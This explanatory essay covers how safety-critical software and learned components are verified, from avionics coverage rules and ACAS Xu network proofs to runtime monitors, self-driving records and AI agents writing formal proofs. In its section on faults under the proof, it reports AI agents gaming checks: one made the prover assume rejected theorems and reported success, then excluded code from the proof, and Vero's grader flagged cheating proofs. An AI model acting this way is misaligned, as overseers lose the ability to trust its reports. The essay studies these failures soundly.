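For level A, tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program raises the wing spoilers if the wheels are on the ground and either the pilot has armed the spoilers or the engines are in reverse. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough. In the first test, the wheels are on the ground, the spoilers are armed and the engines are not in reverse, so the spoilers rise. In the second, only the wheels change. They are off the ground and the spoilers stay down, which shows that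 the wheel condition matters. Two more tests do the same for the other conditions.

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers use proof in place of some of these tests and reviews. They must show that the method is sound, justify every assumption behind it, and still run some tests on the real computer. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises both documents. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380.

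A trained network can satisfy the coverage rules without giving anyone a reason to trust it. The code that runs it is a few short loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. A handful of inputs will exercise every statement and decision in those loops, even if the numbers in the network are random. The network's behavior depends on its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

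### From TCAS rules to an optimized table

After a midair collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978 and another over Cerritos, California, killed 82 in 1986, the US Congress required airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide now carry its second version, TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

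People wrote the logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) by hand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the main steps. TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and estimates when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be. If both the time and the distance are small, it works out what would happen if the pilot began to climb or descend after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough.

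Each step is easy to follow, but the designers added many special rules for noisy sensors, slow pilots and several intruders at once. The result resembled XCON's rule base, and *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) calls the logic difficult to modify. The logic also assumed that pilots would obey it. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew followed a controller's instructions to descend instead, so both aircraft descended and collided. TCAS could have prevented this by reversing its advice to the second crew, but its rules did not allow that.

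The replacement, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table of numbers. Its designers assigned probabilities to the ways aircraft and pilots might behave, and a penalty to each kind of bad outcome. A program then calculated the action with the lowest expected penalty for every situation, using *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision.

In a simplified example, the penalty is 1,000 for being at the intruder's altitude when the two aircraft meet and 10 for each step of a climb advisory. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays at its altitude with probability 0.6 and drifts up or down one level with probability 0.2 each. With a climb advisory, it rises one level with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put.

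Suppose one step remains and the aircraft is level with the intruder. Doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 1,000 = 600. Climbing has an expected penalty of 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210, so the program records "climb, 210". After filling in that column, it uses the figures to calculate the expected penalties with two steps left. For an aircraft level with the intruder, the expected penalty for climbing is then 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 210 = 60.

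| Levels above the intruder | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Climb, 210 | Climb, 60 |
| 1 | Climb, 10 | Climb, 12 |
| 2 | No alert, 0 | No alert, 2 |

An aircraft two levels up with two steps left could still drift into danger, but the penalty for that risk is only 2, while the penalty for an alert is 10, so the table gives no alert. TCAS handles such cases badly because it assumes aircraft will continue in a straight line. For instance, it may alert a pilot who is climbing but plans to level off safely below another aircraft.

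The real calculation used up to 10 million states, took about 10 minutes on one desktop processor, and produced a table of about 300 MB. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that simulations with recorded radar data showed significant improvements in safety and everyday operation. *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, likewise attributes far fewer needless alerts and better safety to billions of simulated flight hours. Most of this evidence comes from the designers' own simulations, so it depends on how well their models match real pilots.

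### Proving things about the table

Nobody can explain most of the table's entries in words, but the table is finite, so a program can check each one. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues worked out conditions under which an advisory is provably safe, then compared them with the entries in a version of ACAS X.

In an example with invented figures, two aircraft at the same altitude will meet in 20 seconds, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. The pilot takes 5 seconds to react and about 3 more to reach that rate, so the aircraft climbs about 336 feet before they meet. If safety requires 100 feet of vertical separation, the advice is safe. With only 8 seconds left, the aircraft would climb about 36 feet, and the advice would come too late. Because the calculation is a formula, it also covers every starting time between 8 and 20 seconds.

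Jeannin and colleagues found cases in which the table's advice conflicted with their safety theorem, and reported them while ACAS X was still in development. The theorem assumes that the intruder behaves within stated limits and that the pilot complies, so it does not cover a pilot who ignores the advice, as happened at Überlingen.

### Replacing the table with networks

ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, recommends turns. Its table needed more than 2 GB, which was a problem for approved aircraft computers because they have little memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and together these fit in less than 3 MB. The system selects a network based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will reach the same altitude. That network takes five measurements, such as distance and speed, and scores five possible actions. The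 system recommends the action with the lowest score.

The networks were unusually good candidates for proof because they had few inputs and the table showed what they were supposed to do. But they also gave answers between the table's entries, so checking every entry was no longer enough. Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that could prove some properties of a neural network for every input in a range. Each network it was tested on has 300 units called ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once someone fixes which of the two every ReLU does, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one.

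A network with two ReLUs might output max(0, x) + max(0, −x). To prove that the output never exceeds 2 when x lies between −1 and 2, one could check all four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. But if x lies between 0.5 and 2, the first ReLU returns x and the second returns zero, so only one combination needs checking.

Reluplex uses this shortcut wherever it can. It searches for an input that breaks the property, at first allowing ReLUs to have inconsistent values. It then repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only after several attempts to repair the same ReLU. Each split narrows the range of values elsewhere, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled the rest. If no case contains an input that breaks the property, the property holds.

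| Property | Networks proved | Networks with a counterexample | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst action | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| For an intruder directly ahead, the output is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | 0 | 0 |
| With a large vertical separation, the output is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
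| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" before, the output is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Four further properties, each for one network | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The 35 counterexamples were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. This was another specification that did not match what its writers wanted. The other counterexample was a real disagreement with the table, and the researchers planned to fix it by retraining. The first row alone took about four and a half days of computing. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks.

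### The networks in flight

These properties concern one output at a time, but avoiding collisions depends on a long series of outputs and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the complete loop. They made the task easy for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with their outputs and an intruder that flies straight.

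Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks, so that the networks received only a finite number of inputs. They started from every possible near-collision (a horizontal distance under 500 feet at the same altitude) and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether any normal starting position led there. Within about a minute they found starting positions that did. When they replayed these encounters without rounding, the original networks also failed. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of a faster intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path.

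Random simulation would probably have missed the most surprising cases. It produced an average of 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters when the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and about one per 21 million when they started at different altitudes. Nearly all of these involved a very slow aircraft and a very fast intruder, while the backward search also found failures at much higher speeds.

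Bak and Tran proved that, under their assumptions, no near-collision can occur if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the system rounds its inputs. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. Engineers had trained the networks to replace a large lookup table. Bak and Tran point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like such a table, and treating it as one made the proof practical without requiring the table to be stored.

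### When rounding error breaks the proof

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 when computed from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 has too many digits to store, but it equals 1 if the computer subtracts first. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and different chips add them in different orders, so their results can differ.

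Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex rounds numbers and so cannot fully guarantee its results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed how someone could exploit such errors in another verifier, MIPVerify. They tested it on small image-recognition networks. They dimmed a photograph until the verifier only just declared that no tiny change could alter the network's answer. They then took the allowed version of the photograph that came closest to altering the answer and added changes of less than a millionth. The answer flipped in 82 of 320 trials, although the verifier had ruled this out.

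Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that making the verifier account for rounding is not enough to avoid this if it still proves properties of the ideal network. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested passed networks that misbehaved once deployed.

The proof of Bentley's binary search failed for the same reason: it assumed arithmetic that the machine did not perform. An aircraft maker is more likely than most to avoid this mistake, because it fixes the chip and the code before certification and can analyse that exact combination. It can also use whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of additions doesn't matter as long as nothing overflows. Networks on graphics chips are much harder to analyse, because the chips may add numbers in a different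 order on each run. The attack by Szász and colleagues also requires someone to build a malicious network, whereas Jia and Rinard only had to choose the images.

### European guidance on machine learning

The ACAS Xu networks were trained to imitate a table. A network that finds a runway in a camera image has no such reference, so nobody can write down what Reluplex should prove about it. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* describes "learning assurance", an early approach to this problem from EASA and the Swiss startup Daedalean.

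Learning assurance moves much of the evidence from the code to the data. The developer specifies the conditions in which the component will operate, such as runway types, weather and time of day. The developer then shows that the training data represent those conditions, keeps separate data for testing, estimates how well the component will perform on new images, and checks that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the trained model. An auditor can ask which images cover landing in snow, much as an auditor under DO-178C asks which requirement a line of code serves.

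Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* reports that EASA developed this into a long concept paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024. The concept paper covers systems that assist people (level 1) or work with them (level 2), but not the more autonomous systems of level 3. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, human factors and ethics, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

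As with multicore processors, the regulator is preparing to accept well-organised tests where calculation is impossible. This evidence is weaker than it looks for the most critical functions, because no set of test images can establish a failure rate as low as regulators expect. They expect a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flying).

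### Runtime assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance avoids the problem by not relying on the learned component for safety. Suppose a learned program steers a drone towards a wall that it has to inspect. The drone can brake at 3 metres per second squared, and a small monitor runs ten times a second:

1. The learned program proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the drone's speed and its distance from the wall.
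3. It calculates where the drone would be a tenth of a second later if it carried out the command.
4. If the drone could still stop in time from there, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise it applies the brakes.

At 6 metres per second, the drone needs 6² / (2 × 3) = 6 metres to stop. If it is 6.5 metres from the wall and the learned program's command would keep it at that speed, it would be 5.9 metres away at the next check, too close to stop in time. The monitor brakes now instead, and the drone stops half a metre short of the wall. If the drone can stop at the start, and every accepted command leaves it able to stop, it never hits the wall, whatever the learned program outputs.

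The US Air Force has used the same idea to protect F-16 pilots since 2014. A system called Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to pull up, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. It has saved several pilots who had passed out or become disoriented. Because the system acts so late, it doesn't interfere with normal low flying. Pilots would be tempted to switch it off if it did.

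The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's sensors. If the drone's sensor overstates the distance by 2 metres, the monitor will brake 4.5 metres from the wall and the drone will hit the wall at 3 metres per second. Engineers can allow for an error of known size by setting the monitor to brake earlier. They cannot do this if the sensor fails to detect a glass wall, or if the distance comes from another neural network whose errors have no known limit.

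A monitor also needs a safe fallback to switch to. An airliner, unlike a drone, cannot hover. Bak and Tran note that no collision-avoidance system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that is trying to hit the aircraft, so a monitor could detect the danger and have no safe command to give. For a car, braking is usually a good fallback, though not on a railway crossing.

### Mobileye's rules for a safe distance

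In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a monitor of this kind for cars, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Learned software may plan the driving, but a set of formulas limits what it can do. The minimum distance to the car in front is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the following car and w the speed of the car ahead. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes at its maximum rate B while the following car accelerates at rate a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at only b.

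Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The distance is 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25, or about 55 metres. If the engineers instead set b to 8, assuming that their own car will brake as hard as the one ahead, the distance drops to about 19 metres. The proof is valid for both values of b, but on a wet road the second could allow a crash. A larger b lets the car follow more closely, as impatient drivers do, so a company has a commercial reason to choose a high value.

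The formula also requires the other car's position, which learned software supplies. To guard against errors in that software, Mobileye built two separate perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If each system misses a car once in 10,000 times and their errors are independent, both will miss it once in 100 million. The calculation fails if something like heavy snow makes both systems fail at once.

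### Tesla deletes its code

Tesla's driver-assistance software used to combine neural networks for recognising objects with hand-written code for choosing the car's actions. Version 12, which reached customers widely in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets with a single network trained on millions of video clips, according to its release notes.

Tesla's older code let cars roll through some four-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. In early 2022, after regulators objected, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and switched the feature off with a software update. An engineer could find that behaviour in the code and remove it. To make the same change in an end-to-end network, developers have to choose training clips in which drivers stop fully, retrain the network, and test whether it now stops fully.

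The network drove more smoothly and handled situations that nobody had written rules for, but Tesla still required customers to supervise it. In October 2025 US regulators opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the system had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. Tesla relies on the driver to take over when the system fails, which people do poorly after watching it drive well for hours.

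### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses learned software for perception, prediction and planning. It keeps recognisable intermediate outputs between these stages, such as lists of objects and lanes. In late 2025 it described a separate layer that checks each planned path before the car follows it. The cars use cameras, radar, lidar and detailed maps.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

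| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo made the comparison itself, and it had to adjust the human figure for injury crashes to include those that people never report to the police. It did not adjust the other two human figures, so they are probably too low and understate Waymo's advantage. The weakest result is for front-to-rear crashes, where injury crashes were 48% rarer than for human drivers.

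TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that also found fewer crashes. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for autonomous cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Raw counts can also make Waymo's record look worse than its crash rate does. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

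The gap in injuries is too large for these problems to fully explain. Deaths are harder to judge because Americans suffer only about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had about three over Waymo's whole distance. The record also doesn't show how much the mixed design contributed, since Waymo differs from Tesla in its sensors, maps and choice of streets too.

Cars can earn trust this way because human drivers set a low standard that is easy to measure. Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance, so a real difference shows up within weeks. An aircraft maker aiming at one failure in a billion hours could never collect such evidence. But the figures describe software that Waymo has already used. A new version or a move to a new city needs some assessment beforehand, and Waymo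 (2026) says its software goes through a formal safety review before it drives on public roads.

### Rules for automated cars

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for parts such as brakes and airbags. These standards do not test how well software drives, but some states, including California, require a permit for driverless cars. A federal order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and Waymo's figures come from those reports. Regulators can then investigate or seek a recall.

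Europe requires vehicles to be approved before sale. Under a 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, the maker has to document why its system is safe. An authority audits the maker's safety management, tests the vehicle and receives reports of later incidents. The UN has drafted similar but broader rules based on a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157, contains a formula much like Mobileye's. It covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways. If a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision is more than

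u / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where u is the difference in speed in metres per second. The rule allows 0.35 seconds to react and assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the other car is 12 metres per second slower, the limit is 1.35 seconds, or about 16 metres. Anyone can check that a car which brakes this way will stop closing the gap in time. Whether its cameras will notice the other car soon enough is something the authority can only test.

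## Has AI-written proof removed the cost of verification?

The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on its proof, and few companies could afford to do the same. When the team later added one feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took about another person-year (Donaldson, 2026). Amazon's engineers had similar trouble maintaining proofs in Dafny, a language with an automatic prover. Small edits could make the prover reject code it had accepted before, even when the edits seemed unrelated to it.

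In 2026 AI agents wrote proofs far longer than seL4's, in one case within four weeks. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had expected AI to make formal verification cheap enough for mainstream use. He argued that a model's mistakes do little harm here because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example of such a proof. Suppose x and y can each be true or false, and someone asks whether any choice meets all four of these conditions:

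1. x is true or y is true
2. x is true or y is false
3. x is false or y is true
4. x is false or y is false

Two steps prove that none does. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true, which breaks condition 2, so x must be true. Condition 3 then makes y true, which breaks condition 4.

With two variables, one could just as easily try all four combinations. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and finding a short proof may take great ingenuity. But if each step of the proof lists the conditions it uses, the checker never has to search, so it can be a small program. It works equally well whether a mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the steps. CompCert splits register allocation in the same way. Unproved code searches for an allocation, and only the checker has been proved correct.

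In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, theorems from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Proving one can take an expert hours or days. The model wrote a proof, the proof checker reported the step that failed, and the model tried again, up to thirty times. It proved all 4,257 theorems in the four core parts of Iris without help from an expert. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted, and most of those were easier.

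People had already proved and published the Iris theorems, so some of the proofs may have been in the model's training data. The model also proved 72 theorems that nobody had translated from Coq into Lean, which is slightly better evidence. The October and November projects are stronger tests because they concern programs nobody had verified before.

### Crash proofs for 123 libraries

Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for bugs in open-source software by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each library in the project has *entry points*, small programs that pass an input to the library's code.

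Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company, working with the formal-methods firm Theorem, turned fuzz tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 libraries always exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The theorems cover every input under 64 MB, whereas a fuzzer can try only some of them. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

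OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq (formerly Coq). A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

An agent that tries to prove a false theorem gets stuck, often at a point that reveals a bug. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and drafted fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.

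The theorems are narrow, though, and do not show that a library gives the right answers. They also don't cover the copies of these libraries on most phones and servers, which use ARM or Intel-type processors and so run different instructions from the ones Claude verified. In one case, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its format.

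Anthropic reports that a team of AI agents finished its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens, the words and word fragments in which language models write. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $150,000. Employing a few specialists for several years would cost much more, but few volunteers who maintain a free library could afford $150,000.

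### Signal's messages

Crashing is simple to rule out, but Google DeepMind's November project dealt with secrecy, which takes much more work to define. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that AlphaProof Code had verified the core protections of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, down to the machine instructions.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains what the proof covers. The agents worked on a small test program that uses Signal's own library to open a conversation between two people and exchange messages, compiled for 64-bit ARM processors. The theorems have four main parts:

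- outsiders cannot read the messages
- outsiders cannot forge them
- a thief who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages
- the conversation can become secure again after such a theft

These results apply to attackers with ordinary computers, if the underlying encryption is sound. A separate proof shows that the opening handshake stays secret even from a future quantum computer.

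The work took four weeks. EconoTimes, citing the research paper, reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, while Kohli and Chaudhuri say "over three million". The proof relies on about 26,000 trusted lines, which define the security properties and the behaviour of each machine instruction.

The team also tested whether the theorems were strong enough to be useful by putting two old bugs back into test versions of the program. The agents proved that each bug broke a security theorem. A specification as weak as the one satisfied by x := 0; r := 0; q := 0 would have failed this test. But the proof doesn't cover the code that generates keys, and an attacker who can predict the keys can read the messages even if the rest of the program works perfectly.

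### Why prove the compiled program?

Both teams proved theorems about the machine code of programs written in languages such as C and Rust. Proving theorems about the source code instead requires trusting a formal definition of the language and, without a verified compiler such as CompCert, the compiler too.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that each source language needs its own definition, but programs in all of them end up as the same kinds of machine instruction. One model of the processor therefore works for every language, and it is probably simpler than a model of C.

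Proofs about machine code also catch errors that compilers introduce when the source code contains undefined operations. A compiler removed the security check in Google's Native Client because of such an operation. The check was still in the source, but an attempt to prove the compiled program safe would have failed.

Each proof covers only one compiled file. A new compiler version or a different processor changes the instructions, so someone has to redo the proof. When people wrote the proofs, it made more sense to prove a compiler correct once and use it for every program. If agents can redo proofs with little effort, the advantage of verifying the compiler shrinks.

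### How far has the cost fallen?

The most specific estimate comes from a small project in SPARK, the Ada subset that Praxis sold. An earlier study, *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), describes how AI agents wrote about 78,000 lines of security software at the German company secunet, including encryption routines and the protocols that protect web pages and private networks. Apart from one component that people had written, the agents produced all the code and its proof annotations. SPARK's prover verified all 49,280 of the small theorems that the code had to satisfy.

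A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write and prove one of the encryption routines. With agents, a comparable version took about six hours of human supervision, a fortieth of the time. Including the hours spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions, it took about a twentieth of the time.

Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative, and it should not carry much weight. For most of the software, the proofs show only that it never overflows, reads outside an array or uses a value it has not set. Only a few parts, such as the standard hash functions and the AES cipher, have proofs that they compute the right function.

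The organisation behind the Lean language reports a smaller speedup on a harder problem (Lean, 2026). Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore proved that a safety check in the compiler for Move, a language for blockchain programs, is correct. The proof took 27 working days with Claude's help, four or five times faster than the estimated five to six months without it. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new ideas. He used a version of Claude that is now several versions old.

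*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) shows what one person can now attempt with a few AI agents on consumer subscriptions. Hickey directed the agents without reading any of the proofs, and in five weeks of evenings and weekends they produced a compiler, a RISC-V chip design that he sent for manufacture, and a small program that shares the processor among tasks.

Unlike VIPER's developers, Hickey states the evidence for each step from program to chip separately. The Lean checker verified some of the designs, and automated comparison tools then confirmed that the later circuit descriptions matched the earlier ones. In the version he submitted in August 2026, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells came from designs that Lean had checked. Agents wrote the designs for the other cells without such proofs. The chip is modest, and an ordinary engineer might not have managed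 it, since Hickey is a former professor who built proof systems for many years. Even so, Avra Cohn had needed six months for one of VIPER's proofs.

### Where agents get stuck

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications, and tested agents on them. In one version of the test, agents wrote both the code and the proofs, and in the other they were given the code and wrote only the proofs. An agent solved a project only if it proved every specification within 90 minutes.

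| Agent | Solved, code and proofs | Solved, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code. The specifications it failed to prove tended to come in groups that depended on the same unstated fact. For instance, to prove that a bank's total balance never changes, an agent may first have to find and prove a more general statement about every kind of transfer. On ten of the projects, every agent failed in both versions of the test.

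Newer models are already in use, and the time limit caused part of the shortfall, since both Claude models were still writing proofs when it ran out. Organising the work better also helps. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends easy steps to a cheap automatic prover and saves the expensive model for the hard ones. It solved 60.5% of the Vero projects in the proofs-only version and cut costs by up to 30.9% compared with the strongest rival.

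Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. The agents proved all 250 specifications for their own versions, but only 201 for the original code. In those five cases, the agents gave up speed for a design they could analyse, as VIPER's designers had. A company that lets agents choose the code may get its proof but end up with a slower program.

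### Who writes the specification?

In the SPARK project, the agents wrote an SSH program, which lets people log in to another computer securely. The standard requires each encryption key to come from hashing four items in the order K, H, X, session number. The agents swapped H and X. The prover accepted everything because no specification covered the order, and the opening handshake also worked. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, the most widely used version.

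Testing against someone else's software caught this error because that software's developers had interpreted the standard independently. If the agents had written both ends of the connection, the two ends might have contained the same swap and worked together perfectly.

Agents have done best where people had already settled what to prove. Anthropic used existing fuzz tests and had a published standard for zlib. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the statement Claude proved matched the one in Lean's public mathematics library. Nobody has an equivalent statement of what a new accounting program should do.

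Hickey tries to make specifications easier to get right at both ends. Before any work starts, he writes down what he wants in ordinary prose. Agents look for contradictions and gaps and interview him about them, and his answers become the requirements. Afterwards, the agents supply a *certificate*, a simpler version of the specification for him to read. If S is the full specification and S′ the certificate, Lean has to check that

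S ⇒ S′

so everything in the certificate follows from what the agents proved. For Hoare's division program, a certificate might state that dividing 17 by 5 gives 3 with remainder 2.

This protects the reader from believing too much, but it doesn't reveal what is missing. The certificate r < y follows from Hoare's specification and is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the program had to leave x and y unchanged, so the reader still has to think of that requirement.

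Agents can find some faults in specifications. Ye and colleagues let them prove that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had overlooked. This method catches specifications that contradict themselves or demand the impossible, but it would not catch the missing rule about key order in the SSH program, because the specification could be met without it.

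### Nobody reads the proof

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that a programmer would feel reassured by a 20,000-line proof. Anthropic's proofs are 9,000 times longer. Someone reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than five years to finish them.

People can leave the proofs to the checker, but they still have to read the assumptions it relies on. Signal's 26,000 trusted lines are about three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel. Reviewing them at 100 lines an hour would take 260 hours, and the lines describing the processor are hard to judge without its manual.

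Keles is optimistic about formal verification but thinks people now misunderstand the phrase "formally verified". People could trust CompCert and seL4 partly because other experts had examined what the teams had proved and built further systems on top of them. Even those two had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and there are far too few experts to examine it all. He wants every claim to come with a list of what the proof covers and what it assumes. He also expects proof to help less in software that people use directly, because no formula defines a good user interface.

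### Faults under the proof

Machine models are one weak point. Anthropic's theorems rely on models of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux treats a running program, and an error in either could mean that a theorem does not hold on the real machine. Even a correct model can be incomplete. For example, one that includes only registers and memory would not cover a leak like Spectre, which depends on the cache.

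The software that a proved program runs on can also fail. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib verified in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs depend on.

AI adds another danger, since an agent rewarded for passing a check may look for the easiest way past it. When SPARK's prover rejected some of the theorems for an encryption routine, the agent made the prover assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. On Vero, the grader rejected the best agent's proof as cheating for 14% of the specifications that the agent failed to prove.

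These tricks are fairly easy to spot. A fault in the checker would be worse, because a false proof would then look exactly like a true one. While building his zero-trust system, Philipp found faults in three proof checkers and five *solvers*, the programs that search for solutions to sets of conditions. These faults could let false results through. One of the solvers was z3, which many verification tools depend on.

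His system accepts a solver's answer only if it comes with a certificate that lists the steps, like the two-step proof about x and y. Two separately written checkers usually examine the certificate. AI agents wrote these checkers and proved them correct. The agents cannot edit a specification once a person has approved it, and every finished program comes with a list of what its users still have to trust, much as Keles recommends.

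Philipp then attacked the system by planting faults in it. The proved checkers stopped every attack, but the ordinary programs that enforce the rules let some through in six places, which he fixed. In an earlier test, he swapped two commands at the end of a checker so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The altered checker still passed its own verification, because the proof covered the decision but not the printed message. The proof now covers most of that last step too. The rule-enforcing programs still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

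Hickey's and Philipp's methods address much of what Keles says about hidden assumptions and untrustworthy tools. They do less about the shortage of readers, because both still rely on a person to judge each specification.

### The model behind the proof

Proving that a library cannot crash doesn't make Claude any less opaque. Its opacity does no harm here, because the theorem is about the library and the checker can verify the proof regardless of how Claude found it. But someone who asks Claude for medical advice has no theorem to check the answer against.

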